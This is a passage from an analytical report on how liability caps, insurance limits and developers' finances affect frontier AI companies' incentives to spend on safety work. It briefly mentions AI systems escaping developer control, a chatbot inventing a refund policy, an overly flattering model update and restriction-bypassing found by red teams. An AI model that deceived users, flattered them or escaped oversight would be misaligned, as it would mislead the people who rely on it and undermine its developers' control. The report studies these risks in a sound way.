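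Launch companies also have their own reasons to avoid accidents. A failed launch can destroy an expensive rocket and its cargo, drive away customers and ground the company's other rockets during an investigation. The risk of these losses encourages companies to build reliable rockets, but gives them much less reason to protect people on the ground once a rocket has failed. For example, a system that blows up a rocket when it veers off course may save lives but not the rocket. The incentive to avoid failures may also be weaker for Starship, because SpaceX treats its early flights as tests and expects to lose some vehicles.

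Researchers have no good comparison group for launches covered by the federal indemnity. It has covered every licensed American launch since Congress created it in 1988. In 2012 China, France and Russia promised unlimited coverage above the required insurance, but their rockets, launch sites and regulators were also different. The closest comparison within the United States may be test flights of reusable suborbital vehicles under experimental permits, which the indemnity does not cover. These flights are few, and their smaller vehicles could do much less harm than an orbital rocket.

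## What AI developers stand to pay after a catastrophe

Congress has written special liability rules for oil spills and rocket launches but not for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google contributed to a disaster, no federal law would cap the damages or guarantee that anyone paid the victims. The developer's payment would depend on what victims could prove in an ordinary lawsuit, how much insurance the developer had and how much money it could raise.

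### Suing a developer under ordinary law

Most claims would rest on state law. In a negligence case, victims must prove that the developer's carelessness caused their injuries. Product liability makes sellers pay for harm from defective products, in principle without proof of carelessness. But for alleged design defects, many states require victims to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which makes the case resemble negligence.

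Courts developed these rules long before AI models existed, and it is unclear how they apply. Product liability traditionally covers physical goods, while courts have often treated software as a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. Other courts need not follow this early ruling.

Causation may be hard to prove after a catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a biological weapon. The developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths and could have found the same information elsewhere. The victims would reply that the developer had tested the model for this kind of misuse and therefore foresaw it.

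Victims would also have to show what reasonable care required. A developer can point out that its rivals used similar safeguards, but a court may find the whole industry careless.

Developers may not have to pay for some losses at all, because courts in negligence cases usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. If an AI-assisted cyberattack closed thousands of businesses for a week without injuring anyone or damaging property, the businesses could lose billions of dollars and recover little from the developer. The Oil Pollution Act, by contrast, lets people claim for lost income after a spill.

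These obstacles reduce what a developer can expect to pay, but they affect its incentives differently from a cap. Suppose victims of a $20 billion disaster have a 25% chance of winning full damages, so the developer expects to pay $5 billion. A measure that halved the harm would halve that expected payment, so the developer still has some reason to limit severity. If victims were certain to win but the law capped damages at $5 billion, the developer would pay $5 billion with or without the measure.

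Developers also limit their liability through terms of service, which typically restrict what a customer can claim but do not bind people who never agreed to them.

### Two rival bills in Illinois

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that the bill would shield developers from liability when a model causes death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would cover disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

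Under the Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026), a developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The law would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

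SB 3444's protection is more generous than a cap. A developer liable for $3 billion of property damage would pay $1 billion under a $1 billion cap, but nothing under SB 3444 if it met the bill's conditions. If the damage were $900 million and few people were hurt, the bill would not protect the developer, which could owe the full amount.

A measure that reduced the damage from $3 billion to $900 million could therefore raise what the developer owes from nothing to $900 million. Companies can rarely predict the harm from an accident well enough to plan around such a threshold. Even so, the bill would remove the financial reason to contain a disaster that would clearly exceed that threshold.

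The protection would also be hard to lose. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would keep its immunity. An oil company, by contrast, can lose its cap by violating a federal safety regulation. The international tanker conventions protect owners almost as firmly as SB 3444 would protect developers, but those owners still pay up to the cap.

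OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Two law professors also criticized it to Munis. Anat Lior said the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company's activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get almost total protection in return for very little, and that the bill had no way to enforce its requirement for a safety plan.

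Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. The state would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The bill would make developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. As Munis describes it, the bill would not create similar liability for catastrophes, so their victims would have to rely on ordinary law.

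Both bills were pending in April 2026, when experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. It does not appear to have become law since. Even if it had, its effect outside Illinois would be uncertain, because victims elsewhere could try to sue under their own states' laws.

### Proposals in Congress

Some federal proposals would change liability law, while others would regulate developers directly. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would let victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not need to show that a better one existed. Courts could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limited a developer's liability.

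The draft would settle some unclear points of existing law in victims' favor. For example, it would allow claims for financial harm and treat AI systems much like other products. It would also make a developer and a company that used its model jointly liable when both contributed to the harm, so victims could collect full damages from whichever could pay.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, focuses on what developers would have to do before an accident. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing such risks and hire an outside auditor each year.

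Independent organizations would assess whether the very largest developers' precautions were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test is weaker than requiring the efficient level of care in the economic models. A model with $100 billion of expected benefits and $20 billion of expected catastrophic harm could pass, even if a $1 million safeguard would halve the harm. A developer that passed might cite the result in court as evidence of reasonable care, though the court would not have to accept it.

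Like the House bill, Anthropic's own proposals have moved toward rules on conduct. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed five elements for legislation, all concerning how companies build and release models: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 in April is more direct evidence of its view on liability, but that bill offered near-total immunity, so opposing it doesn't show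 whether Anthropic would accept a cap.

A federal law may become more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill but may meet resistance from President Trump.

### Limits on fines and limits on damages

Some AI laws limit the penalties a developer can owe the state without capping its liability to victims. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks the law's rules on matters such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. It does not limit the damages victims can win.

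Blackburn's draft instead sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for developers that refuse to take part in federal evaluations. Neither amount depends on how much harm a model does, whereas BP's fine under the Clean Water Act grew with every barrel spilled. AI developers face no comparable federal penalty that rises with the size of a catastrophe.

### Which insurance policies might pay

A single AI disaster could lead to claims under several kinds of insurance policy. For example, a criminal might use a model to attack hospital computers, causing patients to die and hospitals to lose income.

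- **General liability insurance** covers bodily injury and property damage, so the developer might use it to pay the patients' families.
- **Professional liability insurance**, which technology companies often buy as "errors and omissions" cover, might pay for the hospitals' financial losses if the developer's product or service was at fault.
- **Cyber insurance** mainly covers attacks on the policyholder's own systems and data, so it might pay little unless the attacker had also broken into the developer.
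- **Directors' and officers' insurance** would respond if shareholders sued the developer's managers. It protects the managers and the company, and would not normally pay the patients or hospitals.

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers ended up covering AI losses because the policies did not exclude them, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

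The broadest of these, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or computer code. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower forms. One removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The other removes cover for injury and property damage from policies on a company's products and finished work.

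Such an exclusion removes cover for only one of many risks at most businesses, but for a company that sells only generative AI, it removes cover for almost everything that could cause a disaster. The company keeps cover for accidents such as a visitor falling in the lobby.

The exclusions are optional, so their effect depends on how many insurers adopt them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. An insurer that gets permission may still leave them out of a particular developer's policy. Insurers may also sell separate AI cover, as they did for cyber risks after excluding those from standard policies.

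Insurance exclusions could also increase what developers pay. If a hospital's insurer will not cover harm from an AI system the hospital uses, injured patients have more reason to seek compensation from the developer, and the hospital has more reason to demand that the developer promise to pay such claims.

### Limits per claim and in total

Even a policy that covers AI limits what the insurer will pay. General liability policies usually set one limit for each "occurrence" and a higher aggregate limit for the policy period. It may be hard to say what counts as one occurrence when an AI system fails. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that approves an entire production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims.

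Suppose a developer has an insurance policy that pays up to $10 million per occurrence and $50 million in total, and a faulty model causes $100,000 of harm to each of 10,000 people. If a court treats the model's fault as a single occurrence, the insurer pays $10 million. If the court treats each injury as a separate occurrence, the insurer pays $50 million. The total harm is $1 billion, so the insurer covers at most 5% of it.

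Developers have struggled to buy policies large enough for the claims they face. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, but everyone agreed that it fell far short of the company's potential losses. Even $300 million would cover only 1.5% of a $20 billion liability.

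Kevin Kalinich, who leads work on cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said in the same article that insurers lacked the capacity to cover AI model providers fully. He said they could not afford the losses if a single mistake by a provider caused many claims at once.

EconoFact, an economics site, reports that some AI companies have considered self-insuring by setting aside investors' money for claims. This can make cash available quickly after an accident, but it does not increase the amount the company can pay, because the money already belonged to the company. It also involves no outside insurer with a reason to inspect the company's precautions.

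In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used without permission, and Semafor reported that some of this would come from the company's own funds. A copyright settlement is very different from a catastrophe, but this one was larger than any insurance policy that a leading developer is known to hold.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus in October 2026, before listing on the stock market. American securities law requires companies to disclose serious business risks to investors, so the prospectus describes what a catastrophe could cost Anthropic's owners.

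According to Anthropic's IPO prospectus, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that insurers may also lack the necessary expertise. The prospectus also lists liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust as possible consequences of a severe incident for Anthropic.

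Companies have a reason to list every possible danger in a prospectus, because investors may sue over one that was left out. The passage is therefore poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. It is better evidence that Anthropic does not expect insurance to pay for one, which agrees with what Aon and the Financial Times's sources said a year earlier.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus also discloses indemnities with no upper limit. Under these, Anthropic promises to pay, whereas in the launch industry the government's indemnity protects the company. Technology companies commonly give such indemnities to customers and business partners, for example to cover copyright claims over a product.

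An uncapped indemnity can raise what a developer owes without helping the people its model harms. If a disaster led to claims against Anthropic's customers and its indemnities covered those claims, customers and victims would both seek money from Anthropic. How much this matters depends on which claims the contracts cover, since an indemnity for copyright claims would not apply to a cyberattack or an epidemic.

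### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

In 2025, Trout tested whether developers could pay a hypothetical $20 billion liability. That equals 2,000 deaths at $10 million each, and is less than a third of what the Gulf spill cost BP.

The largest technology companies could already pay $20 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so that sum was roughly ten weeks' earnings. The startups were less able to pay. Semafor reported that Anthropic had raised a total of $32 billion from investors by October 2025, so a $20 billion judgment would have equaled nearly two-thirds of that.

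A year later, Anthropic could pay $20 billion easily. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. In November it listed on the stock market and announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). If existing shareholders sold 24 million of those shares, as planned shortly before the listing, the company received about $92 billion before fees.

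These sums total more than $220 billion, excluding a concurrent private share sale and before subtracting what the company has spent since. A $20 billion liability would take about 9% of that total. Anthropic had already raised enough privately to pass Trout's test before the listing strengthened its position.

The table compares the two startups. OpenAI's figures date from October 2025, so they exclude a funding round of more than $100 billion it announced in early 2026.

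| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal cap on damages | None | None |
| Insurance | Did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement | Reportedly up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025, a disputed figure |
| Money raised from investors | $141 billion by October 2026, then about $92 billion from its stock-market listing | About $60 billion by October 2025 |
| Cash on hand | $131 billion before the listing | No comparable figure |

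Anthropic may not keep this much cash for long. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times the money it had after the listing. Anthropic expects to pay for much of this from future revenue, but the payments could use up its cash if revenue falls short. Its ability to pay victims therefore depends on when a catastrophe happens and how long the lawsuits take.

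The computing contracts would matter even more if a catastrophe bankrupted the company. Suppose it had $220 billion in cash and no other assets, and owed victims $300 billion in damages and suppliers $200 billion for broken contracts. If all these creditors ranked equally, each would receive 44 cents on the dollar, so the victims would collect $132 billion and the suppliers would collect the other $88 billion.

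If a separate subsidiary develops and sells a model, victims may be able to sue only the subsidiary, even if its parent company is rich. This happened with some polluting plants after the Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* ruling. Victims would have a stronger claim against the parent if it had made the dangerous decisions itself, which is plausible when the parent's top executives approve each major release.

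### Why market value is not money for victims

Anthropic's market value was about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). The company could not necessarily pay that much in damages, because market value mostly reflects the profits that investors expect in the future. Its cash was only about an eighth of its market value.

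The shares also belong to the shareholders, who normally owe nothing for the company's accidents. When one investor sells shares to another, the money goes to the seller. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company would receive nothing from the shares that existing holders sold in the listing.

A company can turn some of its market value into cash by issuing shares or borrowing against future profits. But it would have to do so just after a catastrophe, when investors might expect lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Suppose investors value a developer at $1.75 trillion, made up of $220 billion in cash and $1.53 trillion for its future business. If a disaster destroys 90% of the value of that future business, $153 billion is left. Even if the company could turn all of that into cash, it would have at most $373 billion, including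 its existing cash, to pay victims and all other creditors.

Victims can sometimes share in the value of a business that survives. When the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt, for example, a trust for its victims received a large share of the reorganized company. This works best if the company can keep selling its products, which an AI developer might be unable to do if regulators withdrew its models.

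Shareholders could lose an AI developer's entire market value in a catastrophe, even though victims could not collect it. That risk may encourage care, just as the risk of losing a ship does for its owner. But shareholders might lose much less if the disaster did little damage to the business, for example if it harmed strangers and customers kept using the model.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. This gives the directors more freedom to spend money on safety, but it does not give injured third parties a separate right to compensation or change what they can collect.

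The effective limit on what Anthropic, and probably the biggest technology companies, could pay is now too high to matter much in a $1 billion or even a $20 billion disaster, but it would matter in a much larger one. At $10 million a life, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cause $1 trillion of harm. A developer with $220 billion could pay at most 22% of that, even if victims won every case and no other creditor made a claim. The prospectus also warns of "existential risks to humanity", for which no developer could compensate anyone.

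## How liability limits could affect red-teaming and other safety work at AI companies

AI developers must divide their safety work between harms that happen often and disasters that may never happen. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites these cases as signs that the largest loss from a single incident is growing, even though incidents per use of AI seem to be getting rarer. Google could easily pay a claim of that size, so a liability limit would hardly affect its incentive to avoid such claims. A limit could affect much more how hard a developer works to prevent a disaster thousands of times larger.

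### Preventing AI harms and limiting their severity

Some safety work makes an accident less likely. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that the developer finds its faults before other people do. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Both prevent harm only if the developer acts on the results, usually by adding safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or by withholding the model.

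Other work limits the damage after something goes wrong. A developer can train a team to respond to incidents and maintain a way to withdraw a model quickly. It can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group, so that any fault reaches fewer people. A staged release is also partly preventive, because the developer can fix faults that the first users find.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on computers the developer controls, but nobody can recall every copy once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenAI's testing reflects this difference. In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it had not tested what GPT-5.5 could do after extra training on dangerous tasks. It had run such tests, on biology and hacking, for a model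 whose weights it published.

In the economic models, a company with a low liability limit may entirely drop measures that limit the severity of a disaster, because it pays the same whether or not the disaster is contained. This should apply most to measures that are useful only in a catastrophe. Many others pay for themselves in ordinary use. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. A company that needs to undo mistakes like this will pay for the ability to withdraw a model, regardless of how much it would owe after a catastrophe.

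| Safety work | Main effect | Do everyday problems also justify it? | Likely effect of a low liability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for common faults, such as bad advice | Prevents harm | Yes | Small |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Prevent harm, if the developer acts on them | Rarely | Less testing |
| Filters that block help with weapons | Prevent harm | Rarely | Weaker filters |
| Staged release | Prevents and limits harm | Partly | Shorter stages |
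| Means to withdraw a model | Limits harm | Yes | Small |
| Emergency plans for a biological or cyber disaster | Limit harm | No | The developer may have none |

### How a limit could change a safety budget

Suppose a developer faces ten claims of $20 million each year, or $200 million a year. It also has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $100 billion of harm, which is an expected $500 million a year. Spending $10 million on either risk would cut it by a tenth. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance of an AI catastrophe.

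Spending the $10 million to prevent everyday harms saves $20 million, while spending it to prevent the catastrophe avoids an expected $50 million of harm. If the developer could afford only one, the public would want it to spend the money on preventing the catastrophe.

If the developer's effective limit is $5 billion, it expects to pay only $25 million a year for catastrophes. Cutting that risk by a tenth saves it $2.5 million, so the work is no longer worth $10 million. The everyday claims are far below the limit, so work to reduce them still saves $20 million.

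But a catastrophe could also drive away customers and lead regulators to ban the developer's models. If it would destroy $200 billion of the company's value, cutting the risk by a tenth saves shareholders another $100 million in expected losses. The first $10 million spent on preventing the catastrophe is then worth $102.5 million to the company, much more than the same amount spent on everyday harms.

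The table shows the developer's total spending if each additional $10 million cut the remaining risk by a tenth and the developer stopped when the next $10 million would save it less than that amount.

| What the developer counts | Saving from the first $10 million | Total yearly spending | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday claims | $20 million | $70 million | 4.8 claims a year |
| Catastrophe, all $100 billion of harm | $50 million | $160 million | 0.09% a year |
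| Catastrophe, with a $5 billion limit | $2.5 million | $0 | 0.5% a year |
| Catastrophe, with a $5 billion limit and $200 billion of its own value at stake | $102.5 million | $230 million | 0.04% a year |

A company with this much to lose has good reason to prevent a catastrophe even if the law protects it from most of the damages. It needs only $15 billion of its own value at stake for the first $10 million of prevention work to be worthwhile. At $35 billion, that work is worth as much to the company as the same spending on everyday claims.

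Raising the liability limit would also make little difference to such a company. The first $10 million of safety work is already worth over $100 million, and raising the limit from $5 billion to $25 billion would add $10 million to that value. Trout once thought the industry's main problem was that companies had too few assets. He changed his view after reviewing their finances, because a $20 billion liability was small next to the assets of most leading developers, and because other pressures, such as the race for market share, seemed at least as important. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

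Developers can also lose money without anyone suing them. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists tighter regulation, higher security costs and slower deployment among the possible consequences of an AI failure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. A cap on damages would not have protected Anthropic from the lost sales.

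These private losses do less to encourage measures that limit a catastrophe's severity. Suppose an emergency plan costs $10 million a year and would halve the harm from the catastrophe to $50 billion. The plan prevents an expected $250 million of harm a year, but a developer whose liability is limited to $5 billion would owe the same damages with or without it. If the smaller catastrophe would still destroy $200 billion of the developer's value, the developer gains nothing from the plan. The plan is worth its cost to the developer only if it would save at least $2 billion of that value when the catastrophe happens.

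### When a company's own losses are not enough

Competition for market share can outweigh a company's incentive to avoid even a very large private loss. Suppose that extra testing would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth but delay a new model by several weeks. If the delay added one percentage point to the chance of losing the company's $200 billion of value to a rival, it would cost an expected $2 billion, almost 20 times what the company gains from the lower risk of catastrophe. A more valuable company can lose more from both a catastrophe and falling behind.

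Developers seem to worry that safety work could put them behind their competitors. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's share prospectus says the company may delay, restrict or cancel a release if tests show that it needs more work, and warns that doing so could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally and expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some cited their competitors as a reason.

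Trout argues that competition distorts both how much safety work developers do and how they divide it between everyday errors and rare catastrophes. A developer can win customers by making its chatbot produce fewer false statements, but customers are much less likely to notice that it has reduced a very small risk of catastrophe. Startups that are losing money also need to show investors rapid growth, and may fear running out of cash more than a disaster that will probably never happen.

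The risk of losing its own value also gives a company little reason to be careful if nobody can trace the harm to its model. A criminal might get advice from several models while planning an attack, then delete the records. If investigators had only a 1 in 20 chance of identifying the developer in the example, the first $10 million of work would save the developer about $5 million, less than the work costs. Poor tracing weakens both kinds of incentive because victims don't know which company to sue and customers don't know which one to leave.

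A company also cannot lose more than everything it has. If the catastrophe in the example would cause $1 trillion of harm instead of $100 billion, the first $10 million of prevention would be worth $500 million to the public but still only $102.5 million to the company. The company would therefore have no financial reason to treat the two disasters differently.

Some losses would fall on other developers. Trout gives the example of nuclear power, where accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima led to a backlash against the whole industry. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. If an AI catastrophe cost four rivals $200 billion each, the developer responsible would leave that $800 billion out when deciding how much to spend on safety. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Trout sees the Frontier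 Model Forum, an industry group, as a possible start on something similar for AI, but thinks it is still very far from that.

A government rescue could reduce the company's loss further. Trout thinks a rescue is increasingly plausible because American administrations of both parties have come to see AI as critical to the economy and national security. However, a government that responded to a disaster by restricting the industry would be less likely to rescue it.

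All of this assumes that developers care only about money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of the company's directors. The trust could lead Anthropic to spend more on preventing catastrophes than its shareholders would want. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

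### What developers disclose about their safety work

Published accounts do not show how developers divide their safety spending. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. About $4.1 billion went on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing to run models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff. Safety work presumably accounts for part of these amounts, but the breakdown does not show it separately. Epoch AI's figures for the Chinese developers Z.ai and Minimax do not show it separately either, although they come from detailed documents that the companies published before listing on the stock market.

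Even a company that wanted to report its safety spending would have trouble deciding what to count. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but training it to give accurate answers improves both its safety and its commercial value. Some work also reduces the risk of both minor and severe failures. For example, if a red team finds a way around all of a model's restrictions, fixing the fault may stop people from getting insults as well as instructions for a weapon.

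Philanthropic spending is easier to find but is a poor guide to the companies' own budgets. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. It promised to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026. OpenAI also has a $2 million grant program for research on AI and mental health. Comparing the $2 million with the $1 billion would be misleading because OpenAI did not say how much of the larger amount would go to AI resilience or to preventing catastrophes.

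The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, most of them concerned with dangerous capabilities or with whether models do what people intend. But the institute had asked about that kind of research, so the list doesn't show how many people work on everyday harms.

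Figures for computing power are just as scarce. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team the following year. Trout cites this, along with press reports that developers rushed dangerous-capability tests or ran them only after a release, as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks. These examples, from 2024 and 2025, show specific failures but not how the companies divided their budgets.

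Developers often describe what they test for in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic has set formal thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research that a model does by itself. It also studies other risks, including cyberattacks and discrimination. It says its methods include regular tests, red-teaming and work with outside experts on how an attack might happen. A list of topics does not show how much work went into each one, since one test might take an afternoon and another several months.

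OpenAI now routinely tests how its models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm before launching them. A simulated user talks to the model and responds to its answers, so the tests can find problems that appear only after a long exchange. OpenAI added these tests as families were suing it and other companies over suicides. The timing fits the idea that lawsuits lead companies to focus on harms that have already happened, but bad publicity or concern for users could also explain the change.

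Outside reviews provide the best comparison between companies. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade them in six areas. The table shows the grades for the three highest-ranked companies in the four areas closest to safety work.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms, including safety benchmarks and past incidents | B- | C | C |
| Risk assessment, including dangerous-capability tests | C+ | C+ | C+ |
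| Safety frameworks, the companies' written rules for managing severe risks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety, including plans for controlling very capable AI | D+ | D+ | D |

None of the nine companies got a better grade for existential safety than for current harms. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind did slightly better on risk assessment than on current harms, and much of risk assessment concerns catastrophes, so the grades don't clearly show that companies neglect catastrophes. They suggest that developers are better at testing for dangerous abilities than at planning how to control them.

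The grades also measure quality against an ideal rather than spending. Controlling a system more capable than any person may be harder than stopping a chatbot from giving bad advice, so a company could spend more on it and still get a lower grade. The experts relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, and the Future of Life Institute could not check the companies' claims.

Emergency preparations are especially hard to judge. Z.ai told the institute that it had all five capabilities on a list, including a live drill within the past year and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. OpenAI described its incident plans and its ability to withdraw models, but did not mention a full drill. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. Z.ai's overall grade was D-, so its answer doesn't show that it is the best prepared for a catastrophe.

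Published research is another possible measure of safety effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) measures the share of AI companies' publications that concern safety, but describes the link between that share and the companies' real effort as doubtful. A company may keep its most useful safety work secret, especially if the work describes how to misuse a model.

Trout also cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% of respondents said safety research should have a higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, about as many respondents wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose the strongest answer. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are more neglected than other AI risks. However, the experts were judging the whole field, and most had probably never seen a frontier developer's budget.

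Anthropic's IPO prospectus may not provide better evidence. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else, which is to be expected of a document written for investors.

### The missing study of liability and safety budgets

No published study appears to test whether liability changes how AI developers divide their safety work among different kinds of risk. Such a study would need records of spending or staff time on each kind, from before and after a change in some developers' potential liability. Developers do not publish these records, and no major change in the law has yet affected some developers but not others.

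The closest work is theoretical. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its AI to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use it in a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. The agencies lose money when this happens, so they will pay the developer more for a safer model. They can also do further safety training themselves.

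In the model, the businesses spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because doing so gives each an advantage over its competitors. The developer may spend too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. Making the developer liable as well leads to similar results, since it may pass on the cost in its fees. A limit on the developer's liability might therefore matter less than expected when the harm falls on its business customers, who can bargain over the price.

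Tsoy's model deliberately leaves out catastrophes. It assumes that more safety training reduces accidents at a predictable rate, which is reasonable for common errors that a developer can count. A developer cannot similarly measure how much its work reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Strangers who might die in an epidemic also pay the developer no fees, so they cannot reward it for a safer AI model.

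### Which findings from other industries apply to AI

The finding that companies with few assets take less care is the most likely to carry over to AI. Boomhower's study of Texas drillers and Akey and Appel's study of polluting plants both support it, and the mechanism isn't specific to oil or chemicals. It should apply to small AI companies, including those that retrain a free model and sell the result, and to poorly funded subsidiaries of larger companies. It applies much less to the richest developers, except in a disaster large enough to exhaust their assets.

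The Deepwater Horizon spill may be a better guide to the behavior of rich developers. BP had far more to lose than the capped damages, but neither it nor its rivals had prepared to contain a deep-water blowout, perhaps because no company wanted to be the only one paying for the equipment. AI safety research has a similar problem, because when one developer pays for a discovery, its rivals may benefit just as much. Trout expects this to hold back exploratory research in particular, which has high initial costs and uncertain results.

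BP's engineers treated the cement in the well as an ordinary problem of time and money. A team testing an AI model a few days before launch could easily treat a failed test the same way. If nobody on the team sees the failed test as a sign of a possible catastrophe, the size of the company's liability will not affect what they do.

Results for routine pollution are a weaker guide to AI catastrophes because, while the same maintenance may prevent both small leaks and blowouts, it is uncertain how much the work that prevents minor AI failures also prevents catastrophic ones. Making a model harder to trick may reduce many kinds of misuse, but teaching it not to give bad legal advice probably does nothing to stop a biological attack. A developer could therefore have fewer incidents each year without becoming less likely to cause a disaster.

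The malpractice studies probably understate how strongly AI developers would react to a cap. Developers have less insurance for their worst risks than doctors do, so they would bear more of a large claim themselves.

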